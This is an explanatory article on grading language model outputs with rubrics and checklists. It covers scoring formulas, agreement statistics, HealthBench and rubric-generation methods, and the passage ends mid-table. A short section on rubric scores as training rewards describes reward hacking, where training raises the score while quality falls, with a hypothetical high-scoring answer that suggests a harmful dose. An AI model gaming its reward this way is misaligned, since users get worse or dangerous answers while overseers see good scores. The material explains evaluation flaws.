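# Rubric-based and checklist judging of language model outputs

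## What rubrics and checklists are, and how a model grades with one

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have used rubrics for decades to grade essays and science projects. Since about 2023, AI researchers have also given rubrics to language models, called judges, that grade the output of other language models. A judge can also give a single overall verdict without a rubric, and much of the research in this area is about what changes when it grades against an explicit list of criteria instead.

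### Why models grade other models

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests, but no such program exists for a summary, a cover letter or a piece of medical advice. Automatic scoring of these outputs used to rely on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer that people have already accepted as good. A good summary in different words scores badly, and someone has to write the reference answers first. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared these metrics with human ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One ROUGE variant correlated only weakly with the human ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.165 across the four qualities (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation).

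People can grade such outputs, but it is slow and costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether strong language models could do the grading instead. The researchers wrote 80 open-ended questions, collected about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

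GPT-4 was a worse judge when it had to know the right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten mathematics questions, each with two competing answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and supplying a reference answer reduced them to 3. Models have since improved so much at mathematics that these counts are out of date, but supplying a reference answer still makes sense because it gives the judge something definite to check against. Medical advice has no single reference answer, so a rubric can give the judge something to check against instead.

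### Holistic and analytic grading

The idea of a rubric came from schools. In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, traced the word "rubric" to *ruber*, Latin for red, because monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter. He dates the modern sense to roughly the 1970s, when specialists who scored students' compositions began using the word for their scoring rules.

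Popham's rubric has criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy, which may be holistic or analytic. A holistic scorer considers all the criteria together and gives one overall mark, while an analytic scorer marks each criterion separately and may or may not add up the marks. Language model judges can grade either way. A judge that returns "7 out of 10" is grading holistically, and one that returns separate verdicts on accuracy, tone and completeness is grading analytically.

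A criterion is one explicit requirement, and its weight is the number of points it carries. A level description states what work must look like to earn a particular mark. A checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no questions instead of levels. In Popham's example, a student draws a graph. A completely accurate graph with a suitable title and labels earns three points, an almost completely accurate one with almost all the labels suitable earns two, and an inaccurate one with fewer than half the labels suitable earns one. A perfectly accurate graph with no labels fits none of these descriptions. A checklist avoids this gap because it has separate questions for accuracy, title and labels, but it can't record degrees between yes and no.

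Popham wanted rubrics to have three to five criteria and fit on a page or two. He accepted that longer, more detailed rubrics make graders agree more often, but busy teachers ignore them. A language model can read a long list every time, so rubrics for models have grown longer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, uses ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research assistants with an average of 14.3 criteria per question.

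Liu and colleagues were among the first to bring explicit criteria to model judges. Their method, G-Eval, starts from a prompt that describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps. It then receives those steps together with the article and the summary, and fills in a score. Two snags appeared. The scores bunched on one number, often 3, and the judge returned whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which produced many ties. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probability that the model assigned to each possible score $s_i$ and took the weighted average:

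$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

A judge that assigns probabilities of 10% to a score of 2, 50% to 3 and 40% to 4 now gives 3.3 instead of 3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings of summaries rose to 0.514. Removing the self-written steps lowered it only to 0.500. The choice of model mattered much more, since the same method with GPT-3.5 reached only 0.401, below an older evaluator trained for the purpose.

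*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists G-Eval among the works that turned unstated notions of quality into explicit criteria. It also describes a more fine-grained approach, the atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a single proposition that the output either satisfies or does not. Its examples include HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

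### A worked example

Suppose a user describes chest pain to a chatbot. The chatbot urges the user to call emergency services, explains that minutes matter, and adds that this is certainly a heart attack. It asks nothing about other symptoms. A rubric in the style of HealthBench, with three positive criteria and one negative one, would grade the response like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
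|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +5 | yes | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +3 | no | 0 |
| Explains the urgency | +2 | yes | 2 |
| Names a diagnosis as certain | −4 | yes | −4 |

The response earns 3 points. The positive criteria offer 10, so the score is 0.3. Without the overconfident diagnosis it would have been 0.7.

For the general case, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define a rubric as a collection of $M$ pairs $(c_i, w_i)$, each a criterion in plain language with a non-zero weight that may be negative. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ met and 0 if not. Then

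$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

If a criterion has levels, $v_i$ can take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for the middle level of three. Negative criteria count only in the numerator, so a perfect response scores 1 and a response that meets only negative criteria scores below 0.

A HealthBench average depends on how negative scores are handled. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each response's negative score to 0 before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the same benchmark with negative scores left in place, and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If one response scores −0.4 because it only announces a diagnosis, and another scores 0.8, the average is 0.4 under the first procedure and 0.2 under the second. The first procedure also gives a useless response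 and a dangerous one the same score of 0.

Choosing the weights also requires judgment. Under the chest-pain rubric, a response that meets all three positive criteria but states a diagnosis as certain scores 0.6, while one that only tells the user to call emergency services scores 0.5. A physician might well prefer the second response. A different aggregation rule, such as failing any response that triggers a serious negative criterion, would rank it higher.

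For each criterion, the judge model receives the conversation, the response and the criterion, and returns "met" or "unmet". Ordinary code then calculates the score from these verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call to the model for every criterion, so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next, and they require a short explanation with each verdict. They also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. With three judges, grading one response on the chest-pain rubric would take twelve calls.

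### One response at a time, or two side by side

A judge using the chest-pain rubric grades each response on its own, which researchers call pointwise grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge can use criteria in either method, but a weighted sum is pointwise because it scores a single response.

Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately (pointwise). Pairwise comparison can pick up small differences that pointwise scores miss, but the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs on every question and 100 models make 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but the scores may shift when a new model becomes the judge.

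In 2023, pairwise verdicts often depended on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but a judge with no preference should call a tie both times. The same team reported in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) that pointwise grading by GPT-4 also ranked models effectively and matched human preferences well.

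### How researchers measure agreement

Reliability means that repeated gradings, or different judges, give the same result. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders coincide. It flatters graders when one verdict is common. If two judges each mark 90% of criteria as met, and do so at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

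$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If those two judges agree on 90% of criteria, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa was also lower than raw agreement when Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports against ResearcherBench's criteria. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

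For criteria with several levels, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. This matters when most disagreements are small, as Rao and Callison-Burch found on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference level exactly in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the criterion, and came within one level in 85% to 93%.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, while the rest comes from the graders. If real differences contribute a variance of 8 and grader error contributes another 8, the intraclass correlation is 0.5. Averaging the scores of four independent graders cuts the error variance to 2 and raises the correlation to 0.8, which is the statistical reason to use a panel.

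Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their values. Suppose a person ranks four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Spearman's coefficient, which the G-Eval figures above use, is 0.8. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of responses. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A judge that gives every response two points too many can still have a perfect rank correlation. The extra points don't change the order of a leaderboard, but they can lift a response over a pass mark it should have missed.

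High agreement between graders does not establish validity, the extent to which a score reflects the quality it should measure. Aich and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. The education critic Alfie Kohn made the same point about teachers in *The Trouble with Rubrics*, writing that once graders set their own judgment aside, "we can all learn to give a 4 to exactly the same things."

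### Scores as rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models through reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. If four answers to the chest-pain question earn 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the average is 0.675, so a typical algorithm makes the first answer less likely and the others more likely, especially the last.

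In mathematics and coding, the reward can come from an automatic check. For other tasks, developers have usually relied on a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict, as a single number, how much people would like a new answer. Chen and colleagues object that this number gives little insight into why an answer succeeded or failed. A rubric score comes with a verdict on each criterion.

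Either kind of reward is a stand-in for quality, and training can raise the reward while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. A response would score a full 1.0 on the chest-pain rubric if it recommended calling emergency services, explained the urgency, asked about other symptoms, and then suggested a harmful dose of some medicine while the user waits, because no criterion mentions medicine. Grant Wiggins, an American specialist in school assessment, had a rule of thumb for this problem long before rubrics were used to train language models. According to *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024), his rule was that if a student can score high on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong.

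Errors can come from the judge as well as the criteria. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher scores than summaries by professional writers, even when human graders preferred the writers' work. They warned that training a model on such scores could reinforce its own tendencies. They called the study preliminary, which is fair because the human graders in that dataset had hardly agreed with one another.

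## One rubric for every prompt, or a new one for each

The chest-pain rubric from the last section would be useless for grading a cover letter. A benchmark with thousands of different prompts needs either criteria general enough to fit all of them or a separate list for each one. A fixed rubric is one set of criteria that the judge applies to every prompt in a task, while an instance-specific rubric is written for a single prompt. If $C(x)$ stands for the criteria that apply to prompt $x$, then $C(x)$ is the same for every $x$ under a fixed rubric and changes with each prompt under instance-specific rubrics.

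Many rubrics fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a hospital nurse wants a chatbot to write a cover letter for a job at a school. Here is what each form of rubric might contain:

| Form | Which criteria apply | Example for the nurse's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | The same ones for every prompt | The response is clear |
| Rubric per task type | The same ones for all letters | The letter names the job and the employer |
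| Rubric per skill | A few skills from a standing list | Conciseness, from 1 to 5 |
| Shared core plus prompt-specific items | Some common to many prompts, some new | The response invents no facts; it mentions her work with children |
| Instance-specific rubric | Only criteria for this prompt | The letter explains why hospital experience suits a school |

### Criteria that fit every prompt

A fixed rubric works best when the prompts resemble one another. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) graded conversations in which a chatbot helped people with Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. They wrote eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, plus a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, takes each question separately and gives a probability for each possible answer. A small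 neural network then uses these probabilities to predict the score that a particular person would give.

The network has some weights shared by all 24 human raters and others specific to each rater, because the raters used the scale very differently. Hashemi and colleagues trained it on 741 ratings of conversations with simulated users, then tested it on 223 conversations with real people, who rated their own conversations. Always guessing the average rating gave a typical error of 0.82 points, and using the judge's own answer to the satisfaction question gave 0.90. Using the network with all nine questions reduced the error to 0.42, but the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.35.

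Because every question applied to every conversation, Hashemi and colleagues could remove the questions one at a time and see what each contributed. Dropping the question about redundancy changed almost nothing, while dropping the one about whether citations were present raised the error to 0.57. A fixed rubric makes this kind of test easier, since a criterion that applies to a single prompt gives far less data. But the questions fit because the task was narrow, and a citation criterion that suits technical support would make no sense for a wedding speech.

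### Criteria for the prompt at hand

For a mixed set of prompts, one option is to keep a fixed list of criteria and apply only some of them to each prompt. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined twelve skills, including factuality, logical correctness, readability and harmlessness, and collected 1,740 prompts from 122 datasets. GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each prompt. The judge then scored the response from 1 to 5 on each skill, using a description of every level and a reference answer. On 200 prompts, the rank correlation between these scores and human scores was 0.680, compared with 0.641 when GPT-4 gave one overall score.

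A team can also build the standing list from instance-specific criteria. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) built *Health-SCORE* by grouping similar criteria from HealthBench's health-data tasks and working with experts to condense them into 29 general ones. For example, they merged criteria on preserving a patient's details and on not inventing laboratory results into one on staying faithful to the evidence. For each new prompt, a model rates the relevance of each general criterion, and the judge uses only the relevant ones. Yang and colleagues report 83% alignment between these selections and the human-written rubrics. They designed the list mainly for training, which a later section covers.

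Other benchmarks have new items for every prompt. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, describe how three of them produce a score:

- InFoBench breaks each instruction into yes-or-no requirements and reports the share that the response meets. If a user wants a formal email that mentions a date and stays under 100 words, a formal email with the date that runs to 150 words meets two of the three.
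- BiGGen Bench has a rubric for each prompt too, but with graded levels.
- WildBench takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and gives the judge a checklist for each one, but only as guidance. The judge still returns a single score from 1 to 10.

A WildBench score is therefore a holistic judgment informed by a checklist, and readers can't tell from a 7 which items the response missed.

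### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, mixes shared and prompt-specific criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model generated most of the conversations.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In one rubric, a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. In another, it loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The scoring formula is the same as in the chest-pain example.

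HealthBench has 34 "consensus criteria" that recur across conversations, including one on emergency referrals. Each of its other criteria is specific to a single conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. They graded 3,474 overviews on 41,180 criteria, of which 6,152 were shared and 35,028 (about 85%) were specific to one conversation. Each question had between 2 and 48 criteria.

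HealthBench also groups its thousands of unrelated criteria under broader qualities, including accuracy, completeness and communication. The AI Overviews earned 38.2% of all available points, but their separate scores of 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness are more useful than the total.

The standard judge for HealthBench is GPT-4.1. OpenAI compared its verdicts with those of physicians and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. The F1 for "unmet" combines the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "unmet" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet", so a judge can't do well by always answering "met". Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 graded examples and got 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 that physicians reached with one another.

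These numbers cover only the 34 shared criteria, because the physicians' grades OpenAI released for checking the judge are all on those. They don't directly measure how well GPT-4.1 applies the other 85%. It might do better on them, because a criterion such as the one on warfarin is more concrete than one on adequate context. It might also do worse, because some require specialist knowledge.

Matching the physicians is also a modest standard, because the physicians disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians and found a split verdict in 22.5% of cases. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, since they marked 77% of all cases as met. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

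Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so they found little sign that the disagreement came from a few badly worded criteria or a few strict physicians. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians therefore apply the same criterion more consistently in some cases than in others. Clearer conversations might help a little, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

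### Later expert-written benchmarks

Several professions now have similar benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list PRBench, which covers law and finance, and ProfBench, whose subjects include finance. Experts wrote the criteria for both without help from a language model. XpertBench covers seven fields and has weighted checkpoints for each task. ResearchRubrics and ResearcherBench apply the approach to research tasks. For ResearcherBench, experienced AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for 65 questions and weighted them from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

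All of these keep HealthBench's separate expert criteria for each task. The Chinese benchmark in *ClinConsensus* changes more of the design. Its 2,500 cases come from real clinical practice, with patients' identities removed, and each has 30 yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench lets a response make up for missing one important point by meeting several small ones, but in the Chinese benchmark's main score, a response that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets zero. While writing the rubrics, the physicians could also consult a list of 73 general criteria, such as whether the response suits the user's medical knowledge. The judge never applies this list directly, whereas HealthBench includes its common standards in the score.

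*ClinConsensus* is unusually open about the time and money it took. A physician needed about 8 hours to write an easy case with its criteria, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one. Writing the whole benchmark took nearly 30,000 hours, plus 2 to 4 hours of review per case. The paper estimates the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan. Hashemi and colleagues, by comparison, wrote a single set of nine questions, although they also needed hundreds of human ratings to calibrate the results.

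### What it takes to check a rubric

A fixed rubric can be read in a few minutes, but reading every criterion in HealthBench would take about 800 hours at one minute each, and checking the medicine would take far longer. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, reports an attempt to automate this check for a smaller related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. A language model compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand. After they set aside 150 criteria that were not about medicine, 881 of the remaining 985 had direct support in a guideline. For 67 the guideline had nothing relevant, and 28 contradicted it.

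An 89% rate of support is good, and a physician who departs from a guideline may have a reason. But a wrong criterion in an instance-specific rubric is hard to notice. It affects only one prompt, and every model that answers correctly loses the same points, so the leaderboard looks normal. An error in a fixed rubric would distort every score in the benchmark, but somebody would probably notice it.

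Rubrics also differ in difficulty in ways that are hard to see. In *FLASK*, Ye and colleagues wrote a checklist of up to five questions for each of the 89 hardest prompts, starting from drafts by GPT-4. Responses to these prompts scored lower overall with the checklists than with the general skill descriptions, because the checklists had more specific requirements. However, when Ye and colleagues made responses longer without changing the content, the judge kept its original score most often with the checklists and least often when it gave a single overall score. They used checklists only for those 89 prompts because of the extra work.

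*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different paper from the similarly titled 2023 one by Zheng and colleagues, gives more evidence on difficulty. A simple predictor, given only the text of a criterion without the response or the conversation, predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance on both HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. The authors attribute this partly to vague or inconsistent wording. Some of it surely reflects difficulty instead, because a demanding criterion is harder to meet however clearly it is written. Whatever the cause, part of any score reflects which criteria came with the prompt, and this affects comparisons between scores.

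### Two hard cases

If a user wants a 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper who loses a letter, an instance-specific checklist would include the keeper, the lost letter and the length. A dull story can satisfy all three and score 100%. The rubric's author could add a more ambitious criterion, such as that losing the letter changes the keeper's mind about leaving, but then a better story with a different plot would fail it. The prompt doesn't specify most of what makes a story good, so criteria specific to it tend to be either trivial or tied to one particular plot.

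Fixed criteria such as voice, originality and coherence fit this case better, because they apply to any story without dictating its content. They also leave matters of taste to the judge. Taste mattered even in the technical support conversations that Hashemi and colleagues studied, where removing the weights for individual raters raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60, more than removing any single question did. It presumably matters more in fiction. A sensible rubric for the lighthouse story would grade a few general qualities on a scale and use a short checklist only for the explicit instructions.

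Suppose a user who takes warfarin missed yesterday's dose and asks whether to take two tablets today. The quality of the answer depends almost entirely on whether it advises against doubling the dose. A fixed rubric might have four equal criteria: accurate, complete, clear and considerate. A polished response that recommends the double dose scores 0.75 if the judge spots the error and 1.0 if it doesn't. An instance-specific rubric might give 7 points for advising against a double dose, 3 for suggesting a call to the clinic, and −8 for recommending the double dose. The same bad response, if it also suggests calling the clinic, now scores (3 − 8) / 10, or −0.5. The judge doesn't need to know any medicine, because the criteria already include the fact that doubling the dose is wrong.

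A simpler way to get most of this benefit is to give the judge a reference answer for each prompt. Ye and colleagues did this while keeping their general skill descriptions. Without the reference answer, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.680 to 0.516. Without the descriptions of the score levels, it fell only to 0.646. This suggests that the judge mainly needs prompt-specific information, and that either a reference answer or a list of criteria can provide it. For a question with one right answer, writing down the answer is much less work than writing a rubric. The weighting problem remains, because accuracy should count for more than a quarter of the score here.

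### Averaging scores from different rubrics

Benchmarks with instance-specific rubrics still publish a single number per model, and there is more than one way to calculate it. HealthBench scores each response and then averages the scores. Malaquias Junior and colleagues followed InFoBench in their own benchmark, *Prosa*, which has 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. They pooled all the criteria and calculated the share that a model meets:

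$$\text{pooled score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n}$$

Here $c_1$ is the number of criteria that the model meets on the first question, $k_1$ is the number of criteria that the question has, and so on for all $n$ questions. The two methods can rank models differently. Imagine a benchmark with just two questions, one with 2 criteria and one with 48:

| Model | Short rubric | Long rubric | Average of the two scores | Pooled share |
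|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 24 of 48 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 36 of 48 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Model A wins if every question has equal weight, but model B wins if every criterion has equal weight. Pooling the criteria gives the long rubric 24 times the influence of the short one, though it may be longer only because its author was more thorough. The Chinese medical benchmark avoids this problem by using thirty criteria for every case, but that does not make the cases equally difficult.

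Scores from different rubrics also need a common zero before they can be averaged. Rao and Callison-Burch had to handle rubrics with only negative criteria, which have no positive points to divide by. Their software starts such a response at 1 and subtracts each triggered penalty's share of the total penalty points. If the penalties are 8 and 2 points and the response triggers only the smaller one, it scores 0.8. That is reasonable for one prompt, but an empty response would score 1 on this rubric and 0 on a rubric with only positive criteria, so an average over both kinds mixes two scales.

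Even so, the average can be a fair way to compare models if they all answer the same prompts. Write the score of model $m$ on question $q$ as

$$s_{mq} = a_m + d_q + e_{mq}$$

where $a_m$ is the general quality of the model, $d_q$ is how generous the rubric for that question is, and $e_{mq}$ is everything else. If models A and B answer the same questions, every $d_q$ appears in both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference between the models survives, but the level does not mean much. A score of 0.6 on HealthBench and 0.6 on PRBench do not show that a model is equally good at medicine and law, and a higher score on one group of HealthBench questions than on another may only mean that the physicians there were more generous.

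The cancellation also fails if the rubrics suit some models better than others, because that effect is part of $e_{mq}$. Criteria drawn from a model's own answers may favour that model. In *Prosa*, GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing answers from three strong models, including itself and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both among the 16 models the benchmark then ranked.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues offer the best evidence that a ranking can be stable anyway. Three judges from different companies ranked all 16 models in the same order, after the researchers had filtered out 34.9% of the criteria. The filter removed, among others, criteria that every model met or every model failed, and criteria that the two best models failed but the worst passed. Removing criteria of the last kind discards evidence against the ranking, so some of the agreement comes from the filter. Without any filtering,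 14 of the 16 models still held the same rank for every pair of judges, which is the more convincing result.

The filtering also widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points. Most of this increase could be arithmetic. Removing a criterion that every model meets, or that every model fails, leaves the differences in raw points unchanged but shrinks the number that all the scores are divided by. If all the removed criteria had been of these two kinds, the gaps would have grown by 54% with no real improvement in the benchmark.

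The choice of judge also affects how high the scores are. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of two judges on ResearcherBench, OpenAI's research assistant averaged 0.62 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 0.77 when Gemini 3 Flash was. Both judges ranked Google's assistant above it, but the difference was statistically significant only in Claude's scores. The two judges agreed more consistently on which questions were hard than on which system was best.

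Shared criteria are easier to interpret. If a model refers users to emergency care in 80% of the conversations that call for it, readers can understand that number without knowing the rest of the rubric and compare it with the rate for next year's model. The figure still depends on people agreeing about what counts as a proper referral. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the emergency-referral cases, a higher rate than for most of HealthBench's other themes.

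## Who writes the criteria

Physicians, lawyers and other experts wrote most of the rubrics in the last section, often spending several hours per prompt. A language model or the person who will use the output can also write the criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, models now write most rubrics. The quality of the criteria depends heavily on what their author, human or model, can see while writing them.

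### Experts and users

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria written by people. Two annotators each read the prompt and wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing any response. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept the criteria the annotators agreed on, and removed subjective or inessential ones. Most of the finished rubrics had 4 to 6 criteria. Annotators also had to include requirements that a prompt implies without stating, such as rest breaks and accessible routes when a user asks for a walking tour for elderly people.

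Zhang and colleagues hid the responses so that annotators could not write criteria to justify a response they already liked. The drawback is that the annotators then had to guess how responses would go wrong.

Users who write criteria for their own purposes usually develop them while reading outputs. For example, a nurse who wants a cover letter for a school job starts with the criterion "sounds professional". She reads five letters and notices that all of them open with the same stock sentence and two claim a qualification she doesn't have. She adds a criterion for each problem, and the rubric now better reflects what she cares about. But she has to grade the first letters again, because their scores came from the old rubric. Her new criteria are also based on the faults of those five letters, and another model's letters may have different faults.

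Outside graders can check whether a user's rubric measures more than the user's own taste. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of user-defined rubrics for revising essays, two English tutors graded 96 of the 192 essays without knowing what kind of feedback each writer had received. The researchers then measured how closely the model's scores matched the tutors' average.

### What a model sees before it writes

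Model authors face the same choice between writing blind and looking at responses first, and they have some further options:

| What the model sees | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Cheap, and favours no particular response | Criteria so general that most responses meet them |
| Sample responses | Shows what responses include and leave out | Criteria that follow quirks of the samples |
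| A reference answer | Supplies facts that the model may not know | Criteria that penalise other good answers |
| A better and a worse response | Shows what might have made the difference | Criteria based on an accidental difference |
| Rubrics for similar prompts | Shows the detail that experts expect | Repeated or ill-fitting criteria |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. When GPT-4o judged which response in each pair was better, it was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone.

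The second figure is below the 50% expected by chance, and ties are a likely cause. Under the rule that Shen and colleagues describe, a response wins only if its score is strictly higher. If both responses meet every criterion, neither wins, and counting such cases as errors would pull the accuracy below chance. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) saw this in *RubricRAG* with general criteria on HealthBench, which judges often marked as met by both the good response and the bad one.

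Prompt-only rubrics don't always reduce accuracy. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with unaided judging on six benchmark sets, using the small model GLM-4.7-Flash both to write the rubrics and to judge. The rubrics lowered accuracy on three sets, including JudgeBench (from 63.1% to 58.6%), and raised it on the other three. With a much larger judge, Qwen3.5-397B, they raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.6%.

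Writing criteria in stages can also help a model that is given only the prompt. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) ask a model for 15 to 20 candidate qualities, at least half of them specific to the request, then have it merge these into 5 to 8 and describe what each score would look like. A small writing model trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher on WritingBench than one trained with rubrics written in a single step. The models compared scored between about 0.5 and 0.87. The writing model was also given its rubric before it wrote, so the staged rubrics may have been better instructions, better grading tools, or both.

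A reference answer is the most direct way to give the criteria writer missing knowledge. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) lets the model see an expert's answer or notes when these exist. Most prompts have no such answer, so many recent methods use sample responses from strong models instead.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues, working at Meta, published the best-known of these methods in February 2026. They call it Recursive Rubric Decomposition, and it works as follows:

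1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first list of criteria.
2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model receives it together with those responses and proposes finer criteria.
3. Two filters remove bad criteria. One discards any criterion that favours responses by a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those by GPT-4o. The other discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
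4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula assigns the weights, with less weight for criteria that tend to go together.

In the JudgeBench experiment, the lists started with an average of 7.4 criteria and levelled off at about 20 by the third round. Lists for simple prompts stopped growing earlier than those for complicated ones.

Suppose seven of eight sample cover letters meet the criterion "explains why hospital experience suits a school". The model might split it into "names a hospital task that school nurses also do" and "describes calming a frightened child". If six letters meet the first and one meets the second, the model splits the first again and keeps the second. The list now separates the eight letters better, but an equally good letter about running a vaccination clinic would lose points for not mentioning a frightened child.

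Shen and colleagues recognise that a criterion may describe a chance feature of one sample, and they rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to contain this danger. Neither addresses it directly, because the filter compares criteria with one another and the stopping rule limits how long the process runs. A criterion that is unique and appears early can still have this problem.

The weights in step 5 come from a mathematical bound on the judge's error, which a later section examines. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the criteria, which records how far each pair of criteria rises and falls together across responses. The weights are

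$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Take three criteria that vary equally, where the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both. The weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the overlapping pair carries 60% of the total weight instead of 67%. Two almost identical criteria would get about 0.71 each, and would together still count 1.4 times as much as one independent criterion. The formula reduces double counting but doesn't remove it, so the redundancy filter still matters.

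Shen and colleagues tested the method with two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Besides JudgeBench, they used PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge picked the better response:

| Source of the criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
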